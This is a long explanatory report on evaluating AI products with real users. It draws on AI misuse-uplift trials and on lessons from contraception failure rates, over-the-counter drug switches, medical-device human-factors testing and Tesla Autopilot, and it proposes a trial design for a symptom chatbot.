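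The trial recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI. Researchers then randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and the leading language models of the time, and 76 to use only the internet, without language models. Participants worked alone on five harmless laboratory tasks chosen to represent skills that people could also misuse. Staff who judged the results didn't know who had used AI.

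Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the core sequence of three tasks, which was the trial's main measure. The risk ratio was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have more than doubled the success rate or cut it by about three-quarters. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without. They calculate that, with so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

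Cell culture was easier, and the result depended on which participants were included. Among all participants, 68.8% of those with AI succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without it, a risk ratio of 1.25 (P = 0.059). Among the 128 participants in the per-protocol set, the figures were 79.7% and 62.5%, a risk ratio of 1.28 (P = 0.025). Only the second result is statistically significant at the usual threshold of 0.05.

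That difference is less important than it looks, because the estimate barely changed. The per-protocol set leaves out 13 people with AI and 12 without it. The published percentages imply that only two of the excluded people in each group succeeded at cell culture. Leaving out all 25 raised both success rates and slightly widened the gap. The tests were also one-sided, so they could detect only an improvement with AI. A two-sided test would roughly double both P values, leaving the second at about 0.05. The researchers tested four individual tasks without adjusting for the number of tests, so one borderline result isn't very surprising.

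The criteria for the per-protocol set measure attendance rather than skilled use, although Hong and colleagues describe the set as estimating the effect under "ideal adherence conditions". Participants had to use their assigned tools at least once and either attend at least 35 of the 39 sessions or finish all five tasks early. Someone who met the attendance requirement would qualify even if they asked the AI a single question and then didn't use it for eight weeks. Use in the AI group ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens (the word fragments in which models process text), and 40% never uploaded an image for the model to examine.

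The set may also have selection bias. Those who attended nearly every session were probably more motivated than those who dropped out, and access to AI may have influenced who stayed. The two groups lost almost the same number of people, which is reassuring, but the kinds of people who left may still have differed between groups.

Other results from the trial suggest that AI gave some help. For nearly every intermediate step, more participants reached it with AI than without. In an analysis devised after seeing the data, the researchers pooled all five tasks and estimated a 1.4-fold increase in success on a typical task, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The models tested are now more than a year old, so these figures should not reassure anyone about current models.

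### Skilled users in a small trial

Suppose AI raises the success rate by 15 percentage points for the 30% of participants who use it well and does nothing for the rest. The average gain is 0.3 × 15, or 4.5 points. With 76 people in each group and success rates near 50%, the standard error of the difference, which is the typical size of the variation due to chance, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{76} + \frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{76}} \approx 0.08$$

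or about 8 points. The average effect is little more than half of that. A one-sided test like Active Site's would detect it about 14% of the time, and the same test reports an effect 5% of the time when there is none. Raising the chance of detection to 80% would take about 1,500 people in each group. If researchers could recruit only people who use AI well, about 140 in each group would be enough.

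Correcting the average afterwards doesn't help much. Dividing 4.5 by 0.3 recovers the 15 points, but the standard error rises to about 27. The division also works only if people who use AI badly gain nothing from it, which is doubtful.

Token and upload counts don't reliably identify the skilled users in Active Site's data, because people can use a model heavily when they are skilled or when they are stuck. Participants who used the models more heavily were not clearly more likely to succeed at cell culture (odds ratio 1.39, 95% confidence interval 0.71 to 2.73), but this is weak evidence that skill makes no difference.

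Dilution also means that a null result can rule out a large average effect without ruling out an equally large effect among the people who use AI best. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026), Vaccaro, Song and colleagues propose planning misuse trials around the smallest effect that would matter for safety, such as a five-fold increase in performance. Active Site's main result seems to rule out an average increase that large, because the upper end of its interval is 2.62. But if the true average were 2.62 and the whole increase came from 30% of users, with everyone starting from the same success rate, success among those users would be about 6.4 times as high.

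A trial may include none of the most dangerous users. If one user in a million would try to cause mass harm, the chance that a group of 77 typical users includes such a person is about 1 in 13,000. The average over everyone with access includes this person, but no trial of ordinary size can measure that average. Researchers can't solve this directly through recruitment. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) point out in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* that researchers must use students, professionals or other experts in place of malicious actors, and that these substitutes have different motives and constraints.

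### Users today and users after years of practice

Paskov and colleagues interviewed 16 people who had run or were running uplift studies. One of them, Expert A, thinks such studies often confuse two questions. The first is how good people are at using AI for a task "right now". The second, which usually matters more for safety, is how well people would perform if the model were released and they became much better at using AI over the next few years.

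In the example above, 30% of people used AI well and the average gain was 4.5 points. If that share doubled with practice, the average gain would be 9 points with the same model. A trial could therefore be accurate at release and out of date two years later. This matters most when a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, because the developer can't take them back.

Other interviewees expect such a change. Expert L, who works for an AI company, said that a complete novice might gain little from a model but succeed at the same task after six months of learning about AI. Expert D thought that the same group of people would perform differently six months later simply because they would be more familiar with language models. Neither had measured this effect. Hong and colleagues' results give the theory less support, though they cover a much shorter period. Participants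 with AI thought it less helpful in the eighth week than in the second. They may have learned its limits, or eight weeks of unguided practice may not teach people to use it well.

Evaluators can't wait for users to gain years of practice before a model is released. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological risk, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) note that AI's effect on learning may be very different over days than over weeks or months, and that long studies are not always feasible before release. They ask developers to predict how a model's performance may improve after release, since better tools and techniques can make it more capable.

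Training participants is one substitute for years of practice. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend varying how much training people have, which tools surround the model, and how often people can try again. A trial with a trained group and an untrained group would estimate both answers that Expert A wants to keep separate. Active Site's four hours of training were a small step in this direction, and Hong and colleagues suggest that future studies train people more. They also say their results may not be a suitable estimate of worst-case risk.

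Training a trial's participants can make them resemble capable users, but it can't show how many real users will become that capable. Evaluators have to estimate that number separately or assume the worst case.

### Which analysis should come first

For trials of AI in general, *Principles and Guidelines* recommends intention-to-treat as the primary analysis. It also recommends estimating the complier average causal effect as a check and defining compliance in measurable terms, such as using the assigned AI tool for more than 80% of tasks. The guidelines are new, and their developers say nobody has yet tested whether following them improves research.

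Analysing all randomised participants first has the same advantages for AI as for medicine, because randomisation protects the comparison and nobody has to define adherence. Bai and colleagues recommend that non-inferiority trials always report this analysis, as the primary analysis or as one of two. Hong and colleagues also counted everyone first, including those who left early.

Mo and colleagues think the order of the analyses should depend on the question. They would put an adjusted per-protocol analysis first when the aim is to learn the effect of the treatment itself, and they advise planning one in any non-inferiority trial where researchers expect at least 5% of participants to depart from the protocol. Their argument seems stronger for misuse than for most medical questions. Carelessness in a trial usually makes an effect harder to detect, which works against a company hoping to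 show a benefit but favours a developer hoping to show that its model gives attackers no help. Putting intention-to-treat first protects against exaggerated effects, but in a misuse trial the greater worry is missing a real effect.

The complier effect may still hide harm, because a person can use an AI tool for every task and still use it badly. A threshold of 80% of tasks, like Active Site's attendance rule, measures how much people used the tool rather than how well. The people who matter most for misuse are those who can get the most out of the tool, but nobody can identify their counterparts in the control group.

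The guidelines' standard of evidence raises a similar problem. Their threshold for new claims about the effects of AI is P < 0.005 instead of 0.05, which makes sense in a field where false discoveries are a concern. For misuse, Vaccaro and colleagues want the opposite priority because, they argue, missing a dangerous model is worse than raising a false alarm. They recommend keeping the threshold at 0.05, recruiting enough people for a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect of concern, and correcting less strictly for multiple tests. At a threshold of 0.005, the same chance of detecting that effect would require about 50% more participants.

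Both sides recommend equivalence tests, which require a developer to show that any effect is too small to matter, instead of just reporting that it found no significant effect. An imprecise result from a small or careless trial then no longer helps the developer, because a wide confidence interval counts against the claim of safety. But an equivalence test can't detect dilution. If most participants barely use the AI, a large enough trial will precisely confirm that the average effect is small.

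It is better to change the trial than the analysis. If researchers recruit capable people, train them and make sure they use the model, few participants will depart from the protocol, and the intention-to-treat and per-protocol effects will be similar. Researchers can then keep intention-to-treat as the primary analysis without hiding much harm. The result will no longer describe ordinary users, which is acceptable in a test of misuse.

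### Do worst-case tests overstate the danger?

Vaccaro and colleagues contrast the average improvement for typical users with the greatest improvement for determined ones, and treat the second as the one that matters for misuse. A common reply, supported by some evidence, is that tests of the greatest improvement overstate the likely harm.

Experts tend to expect more from AI than novices achieve with it. Before Active Site's results were known, specialists and experienced forecasters predicted that 27% of people with AI and 12% without it would complete the core sequence. In fact, 5.2% with AI and 6.6% without it did, so the forecasters had overestimated both the participants and the AI.

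Judging a model by its outputs can also exaggerate the risk. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, by Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), describes a large Amazon study of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks. The researchers set a minimum and a maximum level of relevant education for participants and decided in advance what would count as a worrying result. They then compared people who had the model with people who had only public tools. By a measure of quality, the model's help reached the level of an expert teacher in some cases in all four areas, but the comparison between users confirmed a material improvement in only one.

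Still, the lack of a confirmed improvement in the other three areas doesn't prove there was none. Gupta and colleagues compared average scores, so their study could have missed a large gain among a few participants, just as Active Site's could have. They also deliberately studied people with limited training, not those with more expertise.

A test often overstates the danger in some ways and understates it in others. Active Site turned off the models' safety filters and supplied the laboratory and materials, which made the tasks easier than they would be for a real attacker. It also used novices, gave them only eight weeks, and prohibited them from studying outside the sessions, which made the tasks harder. Nobody knows the relative sizes of these effects, so combining them doesn't produce a realistic estimate.

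The reply's strongest point is about frequency. A worst-case test can show what a skilled and persistent person could do with a model, but the expected harm also depends on how many such people there are, how many would try, and what else would stop them. Treating every worst-case result as a forecast would lead to the same kind of error as the corrected analysis of diabetes drugs, which failed nearly half of the harmless drugs. People would then go without safe products that could have helped them.

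False alarms are easiest to accept when the possible harm is catastrophic and hard to reverse, since one success may outweigh many of them. They are much harder to accept for a symptom chatbot, where most harm comes from ordinary users who leave out a symptom or misread an answer. A trial with a few thousand ordinary users can measure how often that happens.

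## How are medicines, medical devices and cars tested for unsupervised users?

Several older fields test products on people who have only a label, a manual or a dashboard warning to guide them. These fields differ in what they count and in what happens when many people make mistakes.

### Perfect and typical use of contraception

A contraceptive's first-year failure rate is the share of women who become pregnant within 12 months of starting to use it. The Guttmacher Institute, a US research organisation, defines two versions. The typical-use rate covers all women who use the method, including those who use it inconsistently or incorrectly. The perfect-use rate covers only those who use it consistently and correctly.

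The table shows US rates in percent. The pill's rates come from *Latest National Estimates of Contraceptive Failure*, which summarises research by Kost and colleagues based on a 2002 survey of 7,643 women. The other rates come from UpToDate's *Contraception* (2020), a reference table for doctors.

| Method | Typical use | Perfect use |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85 | 85 |
| Spermicides | 21 | 16 |
| Female condom | 21 | 5 |
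| Withdrawal | 20 | 4 |
| Pill (2002 survey) | 8.7 | 0.3 |

Researchers estimate typical-use pregnancy rates mainly from national surveys, in which women recall which methods they used and when they became pregnant. Women under-report abortions, so Kost and colleagues corrected for the missing pregnancies. Perfect-use rates come mostly from clinical studies that record how each woman used the method in each cycle. The correct calculation divides the pregnancies in cycles of perfect use by the number of those cycles, because dividing by all cycles would make the method look more effective than it is.

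Neither rate quite matches the effects that trials measure. The perfect-use rate resembles a naive per-protocol analysis, because women who never miss a pill may differ from other women in other ways, such as how often they have sex. The typical-use rate leaves out pregnancies after a woman gives up the method, which an intention-to-treat analysis would count. This omission is large because more than half of the women who start using spermicides, female condoms or withdrawal stop within a year.

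Publishing both rates helps people make different decisions. Spermicides and female condoms fail equally often in typical use, so a health service has little reason to prefer one, but a woman who is confident of using a method correctly every time is better off with the condom. The gap between the rates also indicates what could be improved. Spermicides often fail even when women use them perfectly, so better instructions would achieve little, whereas most failures of withdrawal come from imperfect use. Implants and intrauterine devices avoid imperfect use by leaving the user almost nothing to do, and at most 1% of users become pregnant in the first year of typical use, according to an FDA briefing document (2023).

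The developer of a symptom chatbot could publish a similar pair of figures: how often people with an emergency reach hospital too late if they follow the instructions, and how often this happens among everyone who asks. But the figures would go out of date quickly, because the developer may replace the model several times a year. Kost and colleagues published their contraception rates in 2008, six years after the survey, but that delay matters little for withdrawal because the method doesn't change. Contraception also has one main outcome, pregnancy, which is hard to miss, and the pregnancy rate for people who use nothing is known. A general chatbot would need a separate pair of rates for each kind of harm, often without a baseline.

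### Three studies before a drug goes on open sale

To sell a prescription drug over the counter in the US, a company must usually show that people can use it safely with only the label to guide them. The FDA's briefing document describes three kinds of study, each closer to actual use than the last.

In a label comprehension study, usually with 300 to 600 people, participants read the drug's label and can refer to it while answering questions about hypothetical patients. For the most important messages, the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for correct answers typically has to reach 90%. In a self-selection study, participants decide whether the drug is suitable for them, and a clinician often checks their decision against their medical history. This can reveal people who understand a warning but don't realise that it applies to them. In an actual-use study, which usually has no control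 group, participants take the drug home and use it without supervision.

The FDA asks for about a third of participants to have limited literacy, because about a third of the population does and people with limited literacy tend to understand labels less well. If a label misses a target, the FDA weighs that failure against the drug's benefits and risks rather than rejecting the drug automatically.

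For safety, the FDA cares most about correct deselection, which is the share of people who decide against the drug among those who shouldn't take it. If $D$ of these people decline the drug and $B$ accept it, the rate is $D/(B+D)$. The rate excludes people who can safely take the drug, so their correct decisions can't hide errors by people who shouldn't take it.

### Lovastatin, refused three times

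Between 2000 and 2007, the drug company Merck tried three times to get approval to sell the cholesterol-lowering drug lovastatin without a prescription. For the second attempt, it ran an actual-use study called CUSTOM, in which 3,316 people at 14 shopping malls could decide whether to buy the drug. In *A Consumer Use Study of Over-the-Counter Lovastatin (CUSTOM)*, Melin, Struble and colleagues judged 84% of the initial decisions appropriate. According to Wolfe's *Testimony on the Public Health Dangers of Making Lovastatin (Mevacor) Available Over-the-Counter*, the FDA's reviewer put the share who initially chose correctly at 14%.

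Wolfe, a doctor at the consumer group Public Citizen, opposed the switch, but the 14% is the FDA's own figure. It counts only people who chose correctly without a doctor's intervention. Many participants had relied on a doctor's advice, which probably explains much of the difference. The Hospitalist's *FDA Panels Vote Against Lovastatin's OTC Switch* reported in 2005 that the FDA's advisers did not expect buyers to consult doctors as often once the drug was on open sale. Among those who used the drug, 55% had at least one condition that the label listed as a reason for caution. The advisers agreed that the dose was safe and effective, but voted 20–3 against the switch.

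Merck then rewrote the label and tested it in SELECT, a study set in a simulated shop. About 72% of participants correctly judged whether lovastatin suited them. MDedge's *FDA Panel Rejects OTC Switch for Lovastatin* reports that, for one version of the label, 439 of 662 people correctly decided against the drug and only 34 correctly decided to take it. According to Wolfe, three-quarters of those who decided to buy it were unsuitable for it, and the share was at least 65% in every subgroup.

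If at least 65% of those who accepted the drug in this group were also unsuitable, about 63 or more people wrongly accepted it. Telling all 662 people not to take the drug would therefore have been right for at least 76% of them, which is better than the participants did with the label. This calculation is rough because deciding to buy a drug isn't quite the same as judging it suitable. The advisers voted 10–2 against the switch, and the FDA refused it again in January 2008.

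### Norgestrel, approved despite unreliable data

Norgestrel, sold as Opill, is a daily contraceptive pill that the FDA first approved for prescription use in 1973. In July 2023 it became the first such pill that the FDA approved for sale without a prescription, although studies of the pill had gone badly in several respects.

FDA reviewers counted 7 of 14 key messages for which the label missed the target. Only 84% of participants understood that nobody who has had breast cancer should take the pill, which can stimulate some tumours. But when the company interviewed 206 women who had had breast cancer, 95% correctly said the pill was not for them. None of these women was being offered the pill, and only 5% had limited literacy.

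The company's actual-use study, ACCESS, began by offering people the chance to buy the pill. Of the 92 participants whom the FDA considered unsuitable for it, only 25 (27%) declined or said they needed to ask a doctor first. The company's figure was 66 of 78 (85%), because it classified some participants' medical histories differently and counted people as declining if they said the pill suited them but then didn't buy it. The FDA objected that people may decide not to buy a drug for reasons unrelated to their health.

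The gap between 95% and 27% may partly reflect differences other than the real offer, because ACCESS used an earlier label and covered other conditions, such as unexplained bleeding. Still, it shows how much an average can obscure. Across all 1,772 ACCESS participants, 85% of decisions were correct by the FDA's count, because most participants could safely take the pill.

The next problem concerned adherence. Norgestrel works best when women take it at the same time every day. In the study, 883 participants recorded their use in an electronic diary for up to 24 weeks. FDA reviewers found that 261 of them (30%) had reported taking more tablets than they had received. The study paid participants for each day they completed the diary, which may have encouraged false entries, but nobody established the cause.

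The company's main analysis found that 85% of participants took the pill on at least 85% of days. If missing diary days count as missed pills and everyone with an impossible total counts as non-adherent, the figure falls to 49%. The company called its analysis "per protocol", but this meant only that it left out days without a diary entry. The analysis did not estimate what would happen if everyone took the pill as directed.

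In a *Decisional Memorandum* (Murry, 2023), the deputy director of the FDA's Office of Nonprescription Drugs explained why the agency approved the pill anyway. The original studies found 2.3 pregnancies per 100 women per year. The estimate from ACCESS was 4.4 (95% confidence interval 1.9 to 8.8), after excluding participants with impossible totals, and the rate in ordinary use might be about 7 or somewhat higher. Murry gives a rate of 14 to 28 for condoms and spermicides, the main alternatives available without a prescription. When they joined ACCESS, 35% of the women were using no contraception. Norgestrel could therefore perform much worse than in its original studies and still prevent many pregnancies.

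Murry expected that a few women with hormone-sensitive cancers would take the pill by mistake and that some might be harmed, but judged that the benefits outweighed this. The FDA's advisers had voted unanimously in favour. The agency also required changes to the packaging where people had misunderstood it. Only 76% understood that norgestrel is not a morning-after pill, so the front of the box now had to make this clear. A reminder to use a condom after a missed pill went on the blister pack, where a woman would see it when she noticed that she had missed one.

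Early evidence supports Murry's expectation about who would benefit. Pharmacy Times' *OTC Norgestrel Widens Access as Pharmacists Guide Use* (2026) describes a survey of 986 pill users in 31 states that found norgestrel was reaching uninsured and rural women and younger women who had previously used less effective methods or none. The survey doesn't show how many pregnancies the pill has prevented.

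The FDA accepted much more error for norgestrel than for lovastatin because the deciding question was whether the people who would buy the drug would be better off with it than without it. Most people who buy a contraceptive need one, and the usual mistake, missing a pill, still leaves them better protected than using no contraception. Supporters of lovastatin also argued that most people at risk were getting no treatment, but the drug would have attracted many people with nothing to gain and others who needed stronger treatment. In SELECT, some participants with heart disease, diabetes or a past stroke wanted to buy lovastatin and already took a prescription cholesterol drug. About half of them said they would switch, and Wolfe warned that for most this would mean a weaker drug.

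### An app that decides who may buy

By the third application to sell lovastatin without a prescription, FDA reviewers doubted that any label could explain clearly who should take the drug, according to FDAnews' *FDA Reviewers Indicate Mevacor OTC Switch Application Not Convincing*. Instead of relying on a label, TACTiC, a later trial of the cholesterol drug rosuvastatin, had 1,196 people enter their health information into a web application that assessed whether they qualified. Its assessment matched a clinician's more than 90% of the time, according to the American College of Cardiology's *TACTiC* (2024). Among those who went on to six months of treatment, 98% used the drug correctly and LDL cholesterol fell by 35%, according to the Cleveland Clinic (2024).

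The application seems to have solved much of the problem that lovastatin's label failed to solve, though the two trials didn't compare them directly. Only 4.1% of participants had limited literacy, whereas the FDA usually wants a third. AstraZeneca, which makes rosuvastatin, funded the trial, and people without internet access couldn't use the application, as the American College of Cardiology's *Study Shows Web App Effective in Determining Access to Statins* (2024) notes.

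US rules published in 2024 allow companies to add such safeguards to a label, according to *Twenty-Five Years of FDA Prescription-to-Nonprescription Switch Approvals (2001–2025)*. A company must first show that a label alone would not be enough, as Citeline's *Statin In Technology-Assisted OTC Study May Be First To Take ‘Fail-First’ Step* explains. AI developers are not required to check whether their warnings work before relying on them, or to replace the ones that don't.

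Correct deselection would be a useful measure for AI. A developer could recruit people who shouldn't rely on a chatbot, such as those with symptoms that need urgent care, and measure how many stop and call a doctor. An AI trial would have better records than ACCESS, since logs record what people typed and don't depend on their memory or honesty.

Norgestrel has one purpose and a short list of people who shouldn't take it, so buyers can decide once whether it is suitable for them. Someone using a general chatbot would have to decide again whenever the subject changed, and no label could list every reason to stop. Software can ask the screening questions instead, as it did for rosuvastatin, but a chatbot would first have to recognise when they were needed, for example when a conversation about planning dinner turned to insulin.

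### Use errors as design faults in medical devices

Medical device makers use much smaller tests for a different purpose. Before selling a device such as an auto-injector, which lets patients inject themselves, a manufacturer may have to run a human-factors validation test. In the usual method, described in 2016 FDA guidance, the manufacturer lists everything the user has to do and identifies the critical tasks, meaning those that could cause serious harm if done wrongly or not at all. For an auto-injector, these include placing the right end against the skin and holding it there until the full dose has gone in.

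At least 15 people from each distinct group of users, such as patients and nurses, then perform the critical tasks with the final design in realistic conditions. They get only as much training as real users would, so if most patients would start using the product at home without training, the participants get none. Observers record errors, near misses and signs of difficulty, then ask participants what they think went wrong.

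The guidance sets no minimum success rate for participants. The manufacturer has to trace each serious error to its cause and decide whether a design change could prevent it. It should first try to change the device itself, then add protective features such as a needle guard, and rely on instructions and training only as a last resort. The guidance uses the term "use error" rather than "user error" because blaming the user tends to end the search for a cause. If several people hold the injector upside down, its two ends probably look too similar.

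A test with 15 people is good at finding common errors but will miss most rare ones. If one user in ten makes a particular error, the chance that at least one participant makes it is $1 - 0.9^{15}$, or about 79%. If one user in a hundred makes it, the chance is only 14%. Manufacturers can therefore use the test to find problems to fix, but not to measure how often people will make mistakes once the device is on sale.

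In Bean and colleagues' study of medical chatbots, users often left out information that the model needed. Under the same approach, a device manufacturer would have to treat these omissions as a fault in the chatbot, because it gave advice without asking for the missing facts, and then test a version that asked. Such tests are small enough to repeat whenever a developer changes the interface.

They would be less reassuring for AI than for an injector, however. An injector works the same way for everyone who presses it correctly, whereas two participants in Bean and colleagues' study described a brain haemorrhage in very similar words and got opposite advice. Fifteen successful conversations are therefore weaker evidence that the sixteenth will succeed. Testers can also list every critical task for an injector, but not for a product that people use for everything from tax returns to chest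 pain.

### Autopilot and the driver's attention

Tesla's Autopilot could steer a car and control its speed, but the driver had to supervise it constantly. Its safety therefore depended on whether drivers would keep watching a system that seemed to need little help.

In August 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, opened an investigation that eventually examined 956 crashes. It found patterns in 467 of them, according to InsideEVs. In 211, the front of the car hit another vehicle or an obstacle even though an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or lessen the collision. In another 111, the car left the road after the driver accidentally switched off the steering function, and in 145 the car left a slippery road.

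If Autopilot is judged by its intended use, the 211 frontal crashes are weak evidence against it, because a driver who followed the instructions could have prevented them or made them less severe. NHTSA rejected this reasoning. During the investigation, it said that misuse by a driver "does not necessarily preclude a system defect", as quoted in The Drive's *Tesla Nearing Recall for Autopilot as Feds Escalate Investigation*. When it closed the case in April 2024, it concluded that drivers expected Autopilot to do more than it could, and that this "critical safety gap" had led to foreseeable misuse and avoidable crashes. Foreseeable misuse apparently played a role in at least 13 fatal crashes.

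These figures don't show whether people drove more or less safely with Autopilot than without it, because none of them is a crash rate. NHTSA could act without that comparison because it was asking whether the design contained a defect that created an unreasonable risk. A product could reduce crashes overall and still have a defect that its maker should fix.

In December 2023, Tesla filed a recall covering more than 2 million vehicles, nearly all of its cars on US roads. In that filing, Tesla concluded that Autopilot's controls might in certain circumstances be insufficient for a system that needs constant supervision, according to NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024). As a remedy, Tesla issued a software update. Teslarati reported that the update added more checks on the driver's attention, and that drivers who repeatedly failed them could eventually lose access to the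 steering function.

On the day it closed the investigation, NHTSA opened another into whether the recall had worked. Cars with the update had crashed, and the agency's preliminary tests had raised concerns. Part of the remedy required owners to opt in, and drivers could easily reverse it. The least careful drivers can decline such a safeguard, so it will protect them least. An average over all updated cars would also include many drivers who were already paying attention.

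Regulators have since focused more on Full Self-Driving, Tesla's more capable system, whose consumer version also requires supervision. In October 2025 NHTSA began investigating reports that cars using it had broken traffic laws, for example by driving through red lights. In January 2026 Tesla stopped including Autopilot in new cars sold in the US. Neither step shows whether the 2023 update made drivers more attentive.

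Of the products discussed here, Autopilot is the most similar to an AI agent that needs human approval. Both rely on people to watch a system that is usually right, and both can change overnight through a software update. The most useful lesson for AI developers is to measure whether users supervise the system and to design for those who don't, because instructions alone don't ensure supervision. They also need to check that users are paying attention. Autopilot relied heavily on detecting force on the steering wheel, which shows that a hand is there but not that the driver is looking at the road. Clicking "approve" is similarly weak evidence that someone has read a command, as Anthropic's test with a dangerous command showed.

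A car's task is much narrower than a chatbot's, though. Everyone can agree on what an attentive driver looks like, a camera can check where the driver is looking, and a serious crash leaves evidence. When a chatbot tells someone to check its advice with a doctor, the developer can't see whether they do, and may never find out if they stay at home with a serious illness.

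## How can an AI system be tested with real users before release?

Researchers who run a trial can phone the participants and ask what they did after closing the app, so they can observe actual use before the whole public has the product. Several of the trial's design choices can turn it into a trial of intended use without anyone noticing.

### A trial of one product

Before starting a trial to decide whether a symptom chatbot should be released, the developer's researchers should rewrite the protocol as statements that an observer can check. For example, an observer can check whether a user answered the chatbot's follow-up questions, called an ambulance when it said to, or spoke to a clinician before changing a medicine. An instruction such as "use responsibly" is too vague to check.

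Participants should resemble the people who will sign up, including those who have no doctor. A reasonable start would be for about a third of them to have limited literacy, which is the FDA's usual target for over-the-counter drugs. Researchers should also recruit people with a new symptom, because healthy participants may never ask a question that matters for their safety. Everyone in the chatbot group gets the app as a customer would, with the same warnings and no lesson in how to use it. Nobody reminds them of the instructions, and people who never open the app stay in the trial.

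Logs record what participants typed and what the chatbot replied. To learn what participants did next, researchers can phone them once after 14 days or, with consent, check their medical records. Calling more often would give better data, but it might prompt people to see a doctor when they otherwise wouldn't.

Researchers should choose the outcome and the comparison before the first participant joins. The outcome could be reaching care too late for a serious condition, as judged by doctors who don't know which group the person was in. People in the comparison group would do what they normally do, which may include asking a different chatbot. The main analysis would count everyone in their assigned group, as is usual for a trial of ordinary users.

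A pilot can expose problems with this plan. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes one at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the US, where ten employees with no laboratory experience attempted a standard task with bacteria. The researchers had expected beginners to prefer a version of ChatGPT with voice and video. In early runs, volunteers found it distracting, and it often told them to press a red button that their equipment didn't have, so the researchers switched to a text version. They also concluded that the task was too easy to show much benefit from AI, since people without it mostly managed. That conclusion is uncertain because staff helped anyone who got stuck.

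A trial with real patients also raises an ethical problem, because researchers can't just record it when the chatbot tells someone having a stroke to lie down. Clinicians have to review worrying conversations quickly and phone anyone in danger, which makes the trial safer than the release. Researchers should at least count these rescues, since nobody will make those calls after release. The alternative is to give people made-up problems. Schwartz and Waters plan a shared "testing sandbox" in which large panels of remote participants use commercial AI systems on such proxy tasks. That protects participants, but they may not behave as they would if they really had chest pain.

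### Rating the design with PRECIS-2

In *The PRECIS-2 tool*, Loudon, Treweek and colleagues (2015) provide a way to check whether a trial's design fits its purpose. They were concerned that researchers who want to inform a practical decision often default to an explanatory trial, which is run under ideal conditions. Their tool rates nine domains of a design from 1 (very explanatory) to 5 (very pragmatic, with the conditions of usual care). For a chatbot, usual care corresponds to ordinary use after release.

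The table shows the tool applied to two invented tests of the symptom chatbot. One is a supervised test in which 200 students work through written cases in a laboratory. The other is the home trial described above.

| Domain | Supervised test | Home trial |
|---|---|---|
| Eligibility: who can take part | 1: only people who pass a test of chatbot skills | 5: any adult who could sign up |
| Recruitment: how they join | 2: paid volunteers from a student panel | 4: an invitation on the sign-up page, plus a consent form |
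| Setting: where it happens | 1: one university laboratory | 5: wherever people use their phones |
| Organisation: staff and resources | 2: an hour of training, with staff on hand | 5: nothing a customer wouldn't get |
| Flexibility of delivery: how strictly researchers fix the intervention | 1: a set first message and a time limit | 4: free use of one fixed version |
| Flexibility of adherence: how hard researchers push people to comply | 1: no advice until every question is answered | 5: no reminders |
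| Follow-up: how closely researchers watch | 1: constant observation | 2: one call at the end, but clinicians phone people in danger |
| Primary outcome: how much it matters to participants | 2: naming the right condition | 4: reaching care too late, as judged by a panel |
| Primary analysis: whose data count | 1: only people who followed the instructions | 5: everyone, as assigned |

The home trial scores lowest on follow-up because of its safety calls. Loudon and colleagues lower that score when an event likely to lead to the outcome triggers extra contact with a participant, as happens with these calls. The trial also loses a point for its panel of doctors, because nobody judges outcomes that way in ordinary care. Reminders would normally lower the adherence score too, but not if the developer will send the same reminders to customers, because they are then part of the product.

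A test with a low score can still be useful. The supervised test suits a developer who wants to know whether the chatbot can help under good conditions. It would mislead only if the developer used it to predict what the public will do. A high score doesn't make a trial reliable, because PRECIS-2 covers only how well the results apply to practice. For example, the home trial's scores in the table would stay the same even if it lost contact with half of its participants.

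An average score can also hide a low score in the domain that matters. *Assessing the Pragmatic Nature of Mobile Health Interventions Promoting Physical Activity* rated 22 interventions, most of them near the middle of the scale, with a mean of 2.93. They averaged 3.73 for flexibility of adherence but 2.18 for follow-up. The researchers mostly left people free to ignore the app but monitored them much more closely than an app's owner would.

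### What practitioners struggle with

In the summer of 2025, Paskov and colleagues interviewed people about 16 studies, which had a median of 110 participants. Only three of the studies had more than 1,000, and seven dealt at least partly with worst-case misuse. Only one interviewee worked for an AI company, so the problems the interviewees describe are mainly those of outside researchers.

The model may change during the study. Expert N, who worked on a cybersecurity study, noticed that a public model had begun to refuse more requests although it was nominally the same model, and the earlier version was no longer available. If all participants with AI access get an update at the same time, the comparison with the control group is still fair, but the result applies to a changing product. If some get it earlier than others, they are no longer all receiving the same treatment. The provider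 can prevent this by freezing a version for the length of the study, which is easy for a developer testing its own product. Freezing makes the study somewhat less realistic, because customers would receive the updates.

Some people in control groups use AI when they shouldn't. Expert A expects this to happen much more than in drug trials, where people in the control group usually can't get the drug. If AI raises its users' success rate by 10 percentage points and 30% of the control group secretly use it, the measured difference will be only 7 points. Interviewees suggested lending participants restricted laptops, blocking websites, keeping the groups apart, and offering an amnesty at the end so that people can admit to cheating. Paying people for good results makes their motivation more realistic, but it also gives the control group a reason to cheat.

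Some of these remedies remove participants who cheated from the data, which amounts to a naive per-protocol analysis. It would be better to keep those participants in and use their admissions to estimate how much cheating shrank the measured effect.

A control group without AI may be the wrong comparison for deciding whether to release a symptom chatbot. People who can't get the new product will use an old one, so a control group that is allowed to do the same is more realistic, and its members can't break the study's rules by using AI. But Expert D warned of a "boiling frog" problem when the point of comparison keeps moving, which resembles biocreep in medicine. In a misuse study, the total change matters, so a control group with no AI is worth setting up even though it is artificial.

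Participants differ in their skill with AI, and interviewees described several ways to handle this. Admitting only skilled people, or training everyone, makes the sample less like the public. Researchers can avoid this by measuring skill at the start and randomising beginners and experienced users separately, so that the two groups being compared have the same mix of skill.

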